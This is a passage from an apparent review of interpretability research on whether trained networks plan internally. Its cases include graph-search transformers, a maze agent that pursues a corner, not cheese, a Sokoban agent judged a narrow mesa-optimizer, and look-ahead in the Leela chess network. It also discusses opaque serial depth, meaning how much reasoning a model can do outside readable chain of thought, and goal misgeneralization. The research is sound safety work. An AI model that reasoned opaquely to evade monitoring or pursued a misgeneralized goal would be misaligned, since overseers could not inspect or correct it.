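For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel and stores the resulting pieces at positions in the input that it doesn't otherwise need. If one position holds B–C–goal and another holds A–E–B, the network can join them at B and gain two levels at once. When Brinkmann and colleagues overwrote the stored pieces, the network's choices did not change on paths of up to four edges but got significantly worse on paths longer than five. Even this tiny network, trained on a single puzzle, learned a heuristic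 as well as the climbing procedure. The heuristic is a fallback rule that sits alongside the climbing procedure in the last two layers and favours children of the current node that are not dead ends.

The network needs a separate copy of the lookup in each layer. Vendrov thought this duplication would discourage search in transformers, but here training produced the copies, at least for six layers.

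### Mixing easy and hard cases

Random trees contain goals at many distances, which may be why Brinkmann's network succeeded with ordinary next-token training. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues tested the effect of this mixture directly in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024). They trained small transformers to name the next node on a route through more general graphs, and varied only how they generated the examples. Simple random graphs mostly need one or two steps of look-ahead, and a network trained on them did badly at five steps, although its training data included some such cases. The same kind of network became nearly perfect when they spread the look-ahead evenly from one step to twenty, without ordering the examples from easy to hard.

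The network joins pieces much as Brinkmann's does, but for the whole graph at once. For each node, it keeps a set of the nodes reachable from that node. If node 1 can reach 3 and node 3 can reach 5, the next layer adds 5 to node 1's set. Because two sets merge at each step, the distance covered can double with every layer. Saparov and colleagues found this pattern in almost all the examples they analysed from the trained networks, but not in an untrained network.

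The procedure generalized across graphs, but less so across distances. A network trained on searches of up to 12 steps could manage 13 and 14 but no more, seemingly because training never required it to merge the largest sets available, so it never learned to. Larger graphs were a bigger problem. As the graphs grew, the share of successful training runs fell towards zero, and bigger networks did no better. Letting the network write out its search step by step didn't remove the difficulty either. Saparov and colleagues conclude that scale alone will probably not produce robust search, but their networks were tiny, and they leave open the possibility that much larger ones would behave differently.

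*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) explains how this success fits with the earlier failure. Small changes make star graphs learnable with ordinary training, at least when the graphs are small. These changes include hiding some of the path during training, varying the length of the branches, and sometimes naming a node halfway along the branch as the target. Each gives the network shorter versions of the same problem, so it can learn to work back one step, then two. The network can learn this even when the Clever Hans cheat remains available.

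Frydenlund also doubts that planning is the hard part. In one variant, the network had to begin by listing each first node with its end node. It identified the first nodes correctly but usually failed to connect them to their end nodes, which requires following edges but making no choices. This fits the worked example, where tracing back from 8 never required a decision.

### Discovering a strategy and executing it

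In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained each model on star graphs of a single size, with only the first node of the right branch as the answer. The model never writes the rest of the path, so it cannot use the Clever Hans cheat. Every training problem has the same depth, so the model cannot build up from shorter ones.

They used 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches. Guessing is right half the time with two branches and a tenth of the time with ten, so they converted accuracy to a score they call skill:

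$$\text{skill}=\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/k}{1-1/k}.$$

An accuracy of 70% corresponds to a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. A model "reaches" a depth if it beats chance by a statistically convincing margin for at least one number of branches, which is a generous standard.

| Model | Preparation | Deepest $m$ reached |
|---|---|---|
| 8-layer transformer | Trained from scratch | 3 |
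| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B and Qwen 3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Instructions only | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |
| All four Qwen models | Fine-tuned to write out the path | 20 (the deepest tried) |

GPT-4o solved paths only two steps longer than the small transformer, which has 1.6 million parameters. Scale helped much more with the number of branches. The small transformer failed on ten branches even at $m=3$, which Qwen 2.5-7B solved perfectly. Total graph size doesn't explain the failures, since GPT-4o solved stars with 31 nodes at $m=3$ but failed on stars with 13 nodes at $m=6$. Bachmann and Nagarajan's five-node paths include the source, so they correspond to $m=4$, just past the longest paths the small transformer learned.

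The most informative result is that models trained on five-step problems still beat chance at up to eight steps, though they did worse as the number of steps grew. Models trained on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Discovering a strategy in training is therefore harder than executing it on a new problem. The arithmetic of combinations above suggests why. Each extra step multiplies what training has to get right all at once, but a network that has already learned the step only needs to repeat it.

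The errors support the same conclusion. When Qwen 2.5-7B failed at depths beyond its training, 95% of its wrong answers were nodes on the correct branch, such as 1 instead of 5 in the example. The model had started working back from the target but stopped too soon. Xu and colleagues also found that when the small transformer solved stars with three or more branches, its attention concentrated on the path to the target. This is weaker evidence, because they did not intervene on the attention.

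In the control with written reasoning, Xu and colleagues trained models to write the nodes from the target back to the answer. The Qwen models learned this in about 20 training updates and were nearly perfect at twenty steps, so the task is easy for models that are taught the strategy. By gradually removing the written steps, Xu and colleagues also got the small transformer to solve six-step stars without written reasoning. This was twice its earlier limit, though it only worked with two branches.

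These ceilings apply to one harsh way of training. Language models usually learn from enormous mixtures of easy and hard problems, which are more like Saparov's data than star graphs of a single size. GPT-4o was also trained on only 100 examples because of cost, though Xu and colleagues doubt that more data would help much, since performance drops abruptly from nearly perfect to guessing. They could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, which dates from March 2026 and is no longer OpenAI's frontier model. Seven steps is therefore a poor estimate of what the best current models can do.

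### How far one forward pass could look

The small transformer's failure at four steps was not for lack of layers, because versions with 16 and 32 layers failed too. A theoretical result from November 2026 shows how large the gap is. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that for any number of layers $L\ge 3$, there is a transformer that looks ahead

$$1+2^{L-3}$$

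steps before each move. Five layers give $1+2^2=5$ steps and eight layers give $1+2^5=33$.

The construction uses the same doubling that Saparov and colleagues found. The first layer records the edges, and the second computes which nodes each node can reach in one step. Each later layer doubles that distance, except the last, which chooses the move. With five layers, the distance grows from one step to two to four, and the step to the neighbouring node brings the total to five. If the target is within five steps through an unvisited neighbour, the model moves to that neighbour. Otherwise it continues an ordinary depth-first search, writing down each move as it follows one branch to its end and then backs up.

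The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. It also assumes that every position in the input can attend to every other, whereas in most language models a position can't attend to later ones. Ma and Sojoudi do prove that a simpler two-layer model, without the extended look-ahead, learns to search graphs that were not in its training data. This result requires fixing the model's first layer in advance and training it on suitable written traces of depth-first search.

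A single forward pass can still do only a limited amount of serial computation. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure the longest chain of elementary operations that a model can perform between one readable output and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculate upper bounds of 4,490 operations for the 1-billion-parameter model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. These are operations such as addition and multiplication, so they don't translate directly into steps of a plan. But the bound grows slowly with size, increasing only 2.6 times when the number of parameters increases 27 times. Complexity theorists also widely believe that some planning problems cannot be solved by any shallow computation, however wide.

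Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, find that this kind of depth mostly follows the number of layers in openly released models and has grown slowly in recent years. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company's current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in depth. The limit comes from the architecture and could change. A model that passed its internal state from one token to the next without turning it into text could reason silently for as long as its input and output allowed. If a model does produce intermediate text, its opaque depth still depends on whether that text is readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that refines a whole passage over many rounds. It puts the model's depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if the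 intermediate drafts are unreadable, and 1.1 times if they are readable.

### A search for one kind of problem

Training can thus produce a procedure that finds routes through new graphs to any goal in them, as test 4 requires. This supports the prediction by Hubinger's group that varied problems favour a general method over stored answers. Their worry that such a method would be hard to reach also looks right, since training could not find a strategy with many parts that only help together. It succeeded when each part was made to help on its own, much as the baby in shard theory learned to reach for the juice before she learned to turn round for it.

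It is less clear whether these networks compare alternatives. A tree has only one path between any two nodes, so Brinkmann's network could get most of its answers by climbing the tree. Saparov's network handled graphs with several routes and kept reachable sets for many nodes, which is the information a comparison would need. But the analysis traced how the network assembled the correct path, and did not test whether making a rival branch better or worse would change the network's choice.

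None of the experiments shows a mechanism that takes goals from different domains. Saparov and colleagues posed the same problems as logic, with sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", and got similar results. But they trained new networks from scratch for this, so the experiment doesn't test whether one network would use the same mechanism for both graphs and logic. Frydenlund warns against treating graph search as a stand-in for search in general, because much of its difficulty may come from meaningless node names and shuffled edges.

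GPT-5.4 managed five steps from instructions alone, without fine-tuning on star graphs. It may have reused something it learned for other purposes, or its training data may have included many graph puzzles. Distinguishing these explanations would require an experiment on its activations, such as finding the components that trace back through a star graph and checking whether ablating them also impairs planning on other tasks.

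## Inside agents trained on mazes and Sokoban

The path-finding networks learned from correct answers. Shard theory is mainly about networks that learn from reward instead, by acting and having some of their actions reinforced. Researchers have examined two small agents of this kind in detail, one that steers a mouse through mazes and one that pushes boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban.

### A mouse trained to find cheese in one corner

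Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for the goals inside a network that another group had trained. Alex Turner, who helped originate shard theory, supervised the project. The network was trained to move a mouse through 100,000 randomly generated mazes, with a reward whenever the mouse reached a piece of cheese, which was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Its input before each move is a picture of the whole maze, and it keeps no information from earlier moves.

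When the cheese was not in the top right, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and headed for the top right corner. Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes with a "decision square", where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using only three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the straight-line and path distances from the decision square to the cheese.

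The effect of straight-line distance to the cheese is surprising, because the mouse can't walk through walls. If the agent's only goal were to reach the cheese as soon as possible, only the length of the walk should matter. Turner had proposed checking for this effect before the project began, reasoning that cheese would have more influence in situations resembling those in which the network had been rewarded. An earlier write-up, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), illustrates the corner's influence with two mazes. The mouse made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner in one, but would not go two squares out of its way for cheese farther from the corner in the other. The effect of straight-line distance from the decision square is less certain, because including it did not improve some of the predictions when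 the team repeated the analysis on new mazes.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, with 32,768 activations in total. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid that roughly preserves the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels and found eleven with high activations wherever the cheese was.

They tested these channels by replacing their activations with activations from other mazes. If the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the swap changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes. If it was in the same place, the swap changed the move in only 11%. So the channels affect behaviour mostly through the cheese's location, although they seem to carry some other information too.

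The team could also redirect the mouse by setting a single activation in one channel to a high value. The mouse often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for places near the route to the top right. Turner roughly estimated that editing all eleven channels would send the mouse to the top-left corner about half the time and to the bottom right 14% of the time.

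For a more systematic measure, Mini and colleagues calculated the geometric mean of the probability, at each step, of following the direct path to a chosen square. This was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. At 0.695 per step, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without an error or a pause only about 3% of the time. Actually moving the cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the team had not found.

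It is debatable whether these edits changed a goal. One reader of the earlier write-up suggested that the channel just encodes where the agent believes the cheese is. Turner replied that a motivation has to be built from parts like this, and Grietzer added that different cheese channels seem to encourage the pursuit of cheese under slightly different conditions. In another experiment, the team subtracted the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese, and the mouse then mostly ignored the cheese. But the same subtraction worked in a different maze only if the cheese was in roughly the same place. This result fits the reader's suggestion better, since the subtraction seems to have hidden cheese at one location rather than made the agent less interested in cheese.

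Later experiments with the same network used mazes without walls. Cheese strongly affected the mouse's moves when it was nearby but had almost no effect from far away, even though a probe could detect from most of the network's layers whether there was cheese anywhere in the maze. With no cheese present, the mouse clearly preferred the top-right corner only when it was near the edges of the maze, and its moves in the middle looked arbitrary.

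### A weak test of shard theory

The maze network fits shard theory's claim that training produces several influences, each active in particular contexts. It is also evidence against the simplest account of reward, in which training selects a single goal that earns as much reward as possible. Reaching the top-right block was never enough to earn the reward, because the cheese could be on any of its 25 squares. The network still learned to head there, and it separately learned to go to nearby cheese.

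But many other theories predict this too. If networks are bundles of heuristics, we would also expect a rule for the corner and a rule for cheese. The architecture might explain part of the distance effect. Convolutional layers pass information only a short way at a time, so nearby cheese could have more influence regardless of how the network was rewarded in training. This explains less easily why cheese near the corner matters more, since these layers apply the same weights everywhere. The corner effect is therefore better evidence for shard theory, although the network's final layers can treat positions differently.

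The experiments also didn't test shard theory's most distinctive claim, that simple influences link up and grow into planning. Nobody showed that the network represents a route. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023) found channels in the last convolutional layer that signal which way to go next. When the cheese was outside its usual block, these channels often pointed along the path to the top right rather than to the cheese. The network could compute these signals by working out a route, or by some method that never represents one.

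### Sokoban and an agent without a built-in model

Sokoban is a better place to look for planning. The player walks around a small grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets, but can't pull the boxes. A box pushed into a corner stays there, so one careless move can make a level unsolvable long before the player runs into the problem.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained an agent called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) on Sokoban. Its core is a stack of three convolutional layers that runs three times before every move and carries its internal state over to the next move. Training was "model-free", meaning that nobody gave the agent a model of how moves change the board or a procedure for searching through them, so it had to learn anything of that kind from reward.

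The DRC agent solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. Three rival designs with built-in planning structures scored 84%, 57% and 56%. However, a large ordinary network without recurrence reached 96%, so a high score alone is weak evidence of how an agent plays.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects. They expected a planner to handle new layouts, learn from relatively little data and make good use of extra time. To test the use of extra time, they held the board still at the start of a level and ran the network for longer before its first move. It solved considerably more levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the agent and measured a 4.7% gain from six extra steps. In the levels that the agent solved only with the extra steps, it had put its first box on a target about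 four steps too early when run without them.

Early in a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step carries a small penalty. Its plan is usually worse than average when a circle begins and improves faster than usual during the circle. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. Versions trained with the option to stand still for a smaller penalty replaced much of the walking with waiting. This is good evidence that training reinforced the circles because they gave the network time to compute.

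### Reading a plan from the activations

Bush and colleagues examined what a DRC agent computes before it moves, checking whether it meets their three conditions for planning: that it forms plans, evaluates them and is guided by them.

To test the first condition, the researchers trained probes to predict, for every square on the board, whether the agent would ever push a box off it and in which direction the next push would go. A second set of probes predicted the agent's own steps. Each DRC layer has 32 channels, each a grid with the same layout as the board. The simplest probes received only the 32 numbers at a single square, yet they performed far better than probes given the raw board. When drawn as arrows on the board, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

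The evidence for evaluation was less direct, because it came from examples that show how a plan changes but not why. Bush and colleagues watched these arrows over the first few steps and found cases where the agent seemed to start with an obvious route, discover that it was blocked and switch to a longer one. Routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once. The predictions became more accurate when the agent had extra time to compute.

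For the third condition, they built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route to the boxes, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route to a target. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the third layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of the walking levels and 80.6% of the box-pushing levels. Similar changes based on untrained probes succeeded in 27.8% of the walking levels and 4.1% of the box-pushing levels.

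These levels were simple and made for the purpose. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a test on difficult levels from the standard collection. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Changing a box's planned direction changed its actual direction 49.3% of the time on average. This rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without immediately trapping the box. The plan therefore influences the moves, but the network keeps revising it. When the researchers imposed a bad plan and then stopped intervening, the agent usually came up with a better one.

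Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a team of language-model agents a trained Sokoban player and asked them to find out whether it planned. The agents had no access to the web or to the original findings of Bush and colleagues, and on average they recovered 75.8% of those findings. They did best on the probes, struggled with interventions and missed that plans grow from both ends. Chung also worked on the original paper, so this support is only partly independent.

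### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the procedure from the network's weights. They could read the plan without probes because 59 of the 96 channels in the agent's three layers, which they call path channels, already represent it. A high value at some square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from that square.

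Suppose a box must move down two squares and then right two squares to reach its target. The finished plan has high values in a "down" channel at the box's square and the one below it, and in a "right" channel at the next two squares along the path. The network builds this plan in several ways at once.

The network builds a route from both ends, the box and the target. Its first layers detect boxes and targets and put some activation on the squares beside them. Small grids of weights, called kernels, then extend the route from each end one square at a time. If a box is going to move down from one square, a forward kernel raises the "down" value on the square below. Backward kernels work from the target. A box that reaches a square by moving right must have come from the square to its left, so a backward kernel raises the "right" value there. Other kernels make turns by passing activation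 from one direction's channel to another's. These are weaker than the straight ones, so a route tends to continue straight until something blocks it.

These kernels partly model the game, because they encode where a box ends up after each kind of push. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative values, which stop a route from extending through them.

The same kernels can undo a bad route. When a path runs into a wall, the negative value at the wall spreads back along the path, square by square, until it weakens the choice that led to the dead end. In one large level, a path growing from the target went straight on at a junction and hit a wall. The negative values spread back to the junction, the network switched to another direction, and the new path met the one growing from the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the negative values at the wall to be positive, the network kept the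 bad route and planned to push the box through the wall.

They repeated this intervention on cases from 512 levels where a planned move had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. It prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in channels for moves more than about ten steps away, and in 48.9% of cases in channels for nearer moves. The second figure may be lower partly because negative values also have other functions in those channels.

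One of those jobs is choosing between routes. If a box could go either down or right, the two directions suppress each other at the box's square. A made-up example shows how this settles a close contest. Let $x$ and $y$ be the strengths of the two directions, and suppose that each round changes them to

$$x' = 1.5x - 0.5y, \qquad y' = 1.5y - 0.5x.$$

The gap between them doubles every round. If they start at 0.52 and 0.50, they are at 0.83 and 0.19 after five rounds, and the weaker one falls below zero in the sixth. The real network has more complicated weights but behaves similarly. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, and the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. Both routes stayed active when the connections between the two directions were removed.

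Finally, the network passes the box's route to channels for the agent's movement. These channels also compute the agent's path to the box, and other channels extract the next step.

Ablation supports this division of labour. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, but let the network recompute their values from the current board, the share of levels solved dropped by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels caused a drop of 10.5%. The larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference, since erasing a random 37 of them still caused a drop of 41.3%. The team also found path channels and the kernels that extend them in four other networks they trained separately.

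The procedure works on boards larger than the 10-by-10 ones used in training, as long as researchers replace the final layers, which accept only one board size. But a plan fades as it gets longer. If each extension kept 90% of the signal, for example, only 1.5% would be left after 40 squares. The unmodified network solved one level at 20 by 20 but failed on larger versions. After researchers multiplied the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2, it solved the level at 40 by 40. (The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix reports that the plan got stuck in a loop at 1.4.) The repair worked as predicted, which is strong evidence that the researchers understood this part of the network.

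### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that they have found an agentic mesa-optimizer, a trained agent that optimizes for its own objective. In their account, the agent searches by growing and pruning paths, and its objective is the strength of the path channels, which determines which route it selects.

This conflicts with what several of the same researchers thought a year earlier. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reported, with low confidence, that the agent does not search. They had seen plans replace one another, but had not found competing plans present at the same time or a value attached to each plan. The later work found the competing plans and the mechanism that chooses between them. The value may have been hard to find because it is spread over the squares of a route rather than stored as a single number.

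It is harder to tell whether path strength counts as an objective. The network does not appear to compare the lengths of routes, even though training penalized every step. It usually takes the shorter route because that route connects to the target first and then suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by starting the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left to build and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter.

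The comparison is therefore partly a race between routes. The network takes some consequences into account, since routes that hit walls lose, but it has no separate measure of how good each outcome would be. Arbitrary differences in the weights can decide ties, and moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. I would call the network a borderline case if a mesa-optimizer must explicitly represent its objective, and a real but very narrow mesa-optimizer under a looser definition.

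The network's search is specialised to Sokoban. It can plan for levels it has never seen because the positions of boxes, walls and targets are inputs. But the effects of a push, the fact that walls block boxes and the aim of getting boxes onto targets are all built into the weights. There is no known place to insert a different kind of goal, such as leaving every box beside a wall. The search is made up of simple rules that respond to neighbouring squares, much as the heuristics hypothesis would predict. Together they produce a search because they feed into a shared competition between routes.

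### The five tests

| Test | Maze network | Sokoban agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A probe reads future information | Not shown beyond the next move | Passed, for box moves up to 50 steps ahead |
| 2. That information changes the present output | Not shown; the edits changed where the cheese seemed to be now | Passed |
| 3. The network compares alternatives | Not shown; the corner and the cheese compete, but perhaps only as cues | Passed, though partly through a race between routes |
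| 4. One mechanism serves different situations | Partly; the cheese channels work in many mazes, but mainly at short range | Passed within Sokoban, including on larger boards |
| 5. The mechanism accepts goals in new domains | Not tested | Not tested, and the known mechanism is specific to Sokoban |

The Sokoban agent's result on test 3 is better evidence than competition between cues would be. The researchers changed the negative values at a wall without changing the picture of the board. This changed only the network's representation of what would happen along one route, and the network chose a different route.

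However, even sceptics half expect search in conditions like Sokoban's, where levels vary endlessly and the agent can carry an unfinished plan from one move to the next. The architecture also helps, because the agent's channels share the layout of the board, so it can learn once how to extend a path and apply the same weights on every square.

Recurrence may not be essential, since Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without it. They found evidence of planning in a DRC agent that plays a simplified version of Pac-Man, too, but that agent was trained separately, so the result doesn't show whether a mechanism learned in Sokoban could also plan in Pac-Man.

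## Inside a chess network: look-ahead and the rules that override it

The Sokoban agent can carry an unfinished plan from one move to the next. A transformer that plays chess in a single forward pass can't, so it has to do any look-ahead within a fixed number of layers. Hubinger's group expected such a network to need something like a tree search to play well. Researchers have tested this most closely on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine whose developers built it to win games rather than to study planning.

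### A network that learned from a search

The chess engine Leela combines a neural network with a hand-written search program. Interpretability researchers remove the search and study the network's policy, the probabilities it gives to the legal moves after one forward pass. According to Jenner and colleagues, the policy alone plays well enough for a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Online ratings are an unreliable guide to absolute strength, though. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) point out that another program without a search tree scored 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess but only 2299 in a tournament of chess programs.

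The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and every square can attend to every other. It computes the score of a move from the final activations at two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on, so researchers have a good idea where to look for information about a particular move. A second output, the value head, estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss from the same internal activations.

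Leela's training complicates any claim about what it learned by itself. The training data came from games that an earlier version of the engine played against itself, choosing its moves by Monte Carlo tree search. This method explores one line of play at a time. At each position along the line, it follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a)+c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N(a)}.$$

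Here $Q(a)$ is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. $P(a)$ is the probability the policy gave the move before the search, $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of tries across all moves, and $c$ sets how much the search explores. Suppose the policy gave a quiet move 60% and a sacrifice 5%. The search has tried the quiet move 80 times, with an average result of 0.1, and the sacrifice 4 times, with an average of 0.4. With $c=2$, the quiet move scores about 0.24 and the sacrifice about 0.58, so the search tries the sacrifice again even though the policy rated it poorly. When the search ends, each move's share of the tries becomes the training target for the policy.

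The network thus learned to reproduce in one pass what a search had found over hundreds of tries. It could do this by looking ahead, or by storing extensive knowledge of which moves such searches tend to choose. Because the training data contained many moves that only make sense several turns later, look-ahead is unusually likely to be found in Leela. Finding it there is weaker evidence about networks that learn from other kinds of data.

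### Tracing a future move

In one of the puzzles Jenner and colleagues used, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6. Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate from h4. The rook's move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. If the network chooses the knight move because of the checkmate, it should represent the rook's move to h4 somewhere while choosing the first move.

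They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and discarded every puzzle that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, since simple heuristics might be enough for those. They also discarded those that Leela itself got wrong, because they would not have known which line of play to look for. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%. Sacrifices like the one on g6 are heavily overrepresented among them. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before filtering.

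For activation patching, Jenner and colleagues made a slightly altered copy of each board, for example by adding or removing a piece. They again used the weaker network to choose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's output. Then they copied Leela's activations on the altered board into its run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time.

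In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the altered square or the first move's landing square also had large effects, as expected from the architecture. Patching the most damaging of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

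An attention head labelled L12H12 often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's (in the example, this would be from h4 to g6). The head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting only this pair's weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would take a probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together did much less damage.

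Other heads seem to compute where a piece could move from its new square. Out of 360 heads, Jenner and colleagues found 22 whose attention follows a knight's moves, 27 that follow a bishop's and 29 that follow a rook's. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, they blocked the heads for the piece making that move from reading its landing square. This lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect, as did blocking a random square.

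A simple probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. The 92% applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and that have one clear continuation, and the probe also receives the first move's landing square.

These experiments used positions chosen for being hard, and Jenner has said that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions. He told Filan, in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, that the interventions had no effect even in some of the chosen puzzles. He guesses that look-ahead always runs to some extent, but often makes no difference because heuristics have already determined the move. The interventions also only made the network's choice of move worse. Jenner had no result for Leela comparable to that of Bush and colleagues, who wrote a new route into the Sokoban agent's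 activations and saw the agent follow it.

Jenner and colleagues claim that the network looks ahead, but not that it searches, because they studied only one line of play in each puzzle. Jenner explains in a post about the work that a network could consider one promising line and, if that line fails, fall back on a move that is usually safe. Such a network would pass test 2 but not test 3.

### Look-ahead or long patterns?

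A critic who replied to the post doubted even the claim of look-ahead. The network might instead have learned patterns that span several moves. It could learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, another piece covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training it could add exceptions for when a black knight on g2 guards h4, or a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check. Such a pattern depends on whether h4 is available, so patching h4 would damage it even if the network never followed the moves to see where they lead.

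The two explanations predict different behaviour in unfamiliar positions. Suppose no training game contained a bishop blocking this checkmate. A pattern-matching network would not have learned to make an exception for the bishop, even if it could compute which squares a bishop reaches. A network that looked ahead would use that general knowledge to find the block. The critic proposed removing one type of checkmate from the training examples for recognising forced mates, but keeping it in those for choosing moves. A network that followed its own predicted moves to the end should still recognise the mate.

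That experiment requires control over the training data. In September 2024, the critic tried something easier and gave Leela's network problems from a German association of chess composers. Composed problems don't resemble ordinary games, and composers design them to be hard to guess. The critic removed problems with unusual rules and kept only those with a single winning move. This left 1,895 problems, of which 1,274 were forced mates in fewer than ten of White's moves.

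The network chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the mates. If it had found these moves by looking ahead to the mate, its value head should also have rated White as winning. But the estimated chance of winning was only about 40% for mates where it chose correctly and about 30% where it did not. The estimate was no higher for short mates than for long ones, and the network chose the right first move more often in the longer ones. When White was far behind in material, the estimate fell to nearly zero even if the network had picked the winning move. The critic concluded that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of the network's strength, but allowed that it might occasionally contribute.

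Jenner thought these problems were so hard that the network often got the first move right by luck, because the move looked natural for other reasons. His own filter was meant to exclude such cases by keeping puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network fails, since Leela is then more likely to have detected the tactic. He agreed that look-ahead may account for only a small part of Leela's strength and that most of its parameters probably store knowledge and patterns.

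He also questioned whether the two explanations are distinct. A pattern for a knight on g6 could extend to its mirror image on the other side of the board, then to any pawn that cannot safely capture, then to checkmates by other pieces. A sufficiently general pattern becomes hard to tell apart from an algorithm. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle, citing the attention heads that serve many positions. The critic replied that real look-ahead can verify a combination nobody has seen, and that this ability, not breadth, was the issue.

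The composed problems are good evidence that Leela's network does not reliably calculate forced mates. They are weaker evidence against short, fallible look-ahead that is one of several influences on the move it chooses. The experiments by Jenner and colleagues do not show that the information at h4 came from following moves rather than from checking the conditions of a pattern.

Another chess-playing transformer, trained only to imitate moves, also had mixed results in tests of generalisation. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports that this network followed the rules in positions very unlike its training data. It adapted its strategy only partly to Chess960, which shuffles the starting pieces, and to Horde, in which one side has far more pawns than usual. Programs with an explicit search adapted better, although against players on Lichess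 the network played Chess960 nearly as well as standard chess.

### Different heads for different positions

Cruz provided the most detailed evidence on how general Leela's look-ahead is. He sorted puzzles by the squares the moves land on, numbering the squares in the order they first appear. The puzzle with the knight sacrifice is a 112 because the first two moves land on g6 and the third on h4. In a 111 puzzle, all three moves land on the same square, as in a series of captures. In a 123 puzzle, they land on three different squares.

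The network handles these types differently. L12H12 is the most important head for 112 puzzles but matters much less for the others. Two different heads, L11H10 and L11H13, stand out in 111 puzzles, and no single head has a strong effect in 123 puzzles. L12H12 also has a larger effect when the line ends in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, has a larger effect in longer lines that don't end in checkmate.

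We would expect this if training had produced separate mechanisms for separate kinds of position. There is no obvious reason why a general procedure for following moves would depend on whether the opponent's piece lands on the square the player just moved to. Jenner and colleagues' average results came mostly from sacrifices of this type, so they probably overstate how much L12H12 matters in chess generally.

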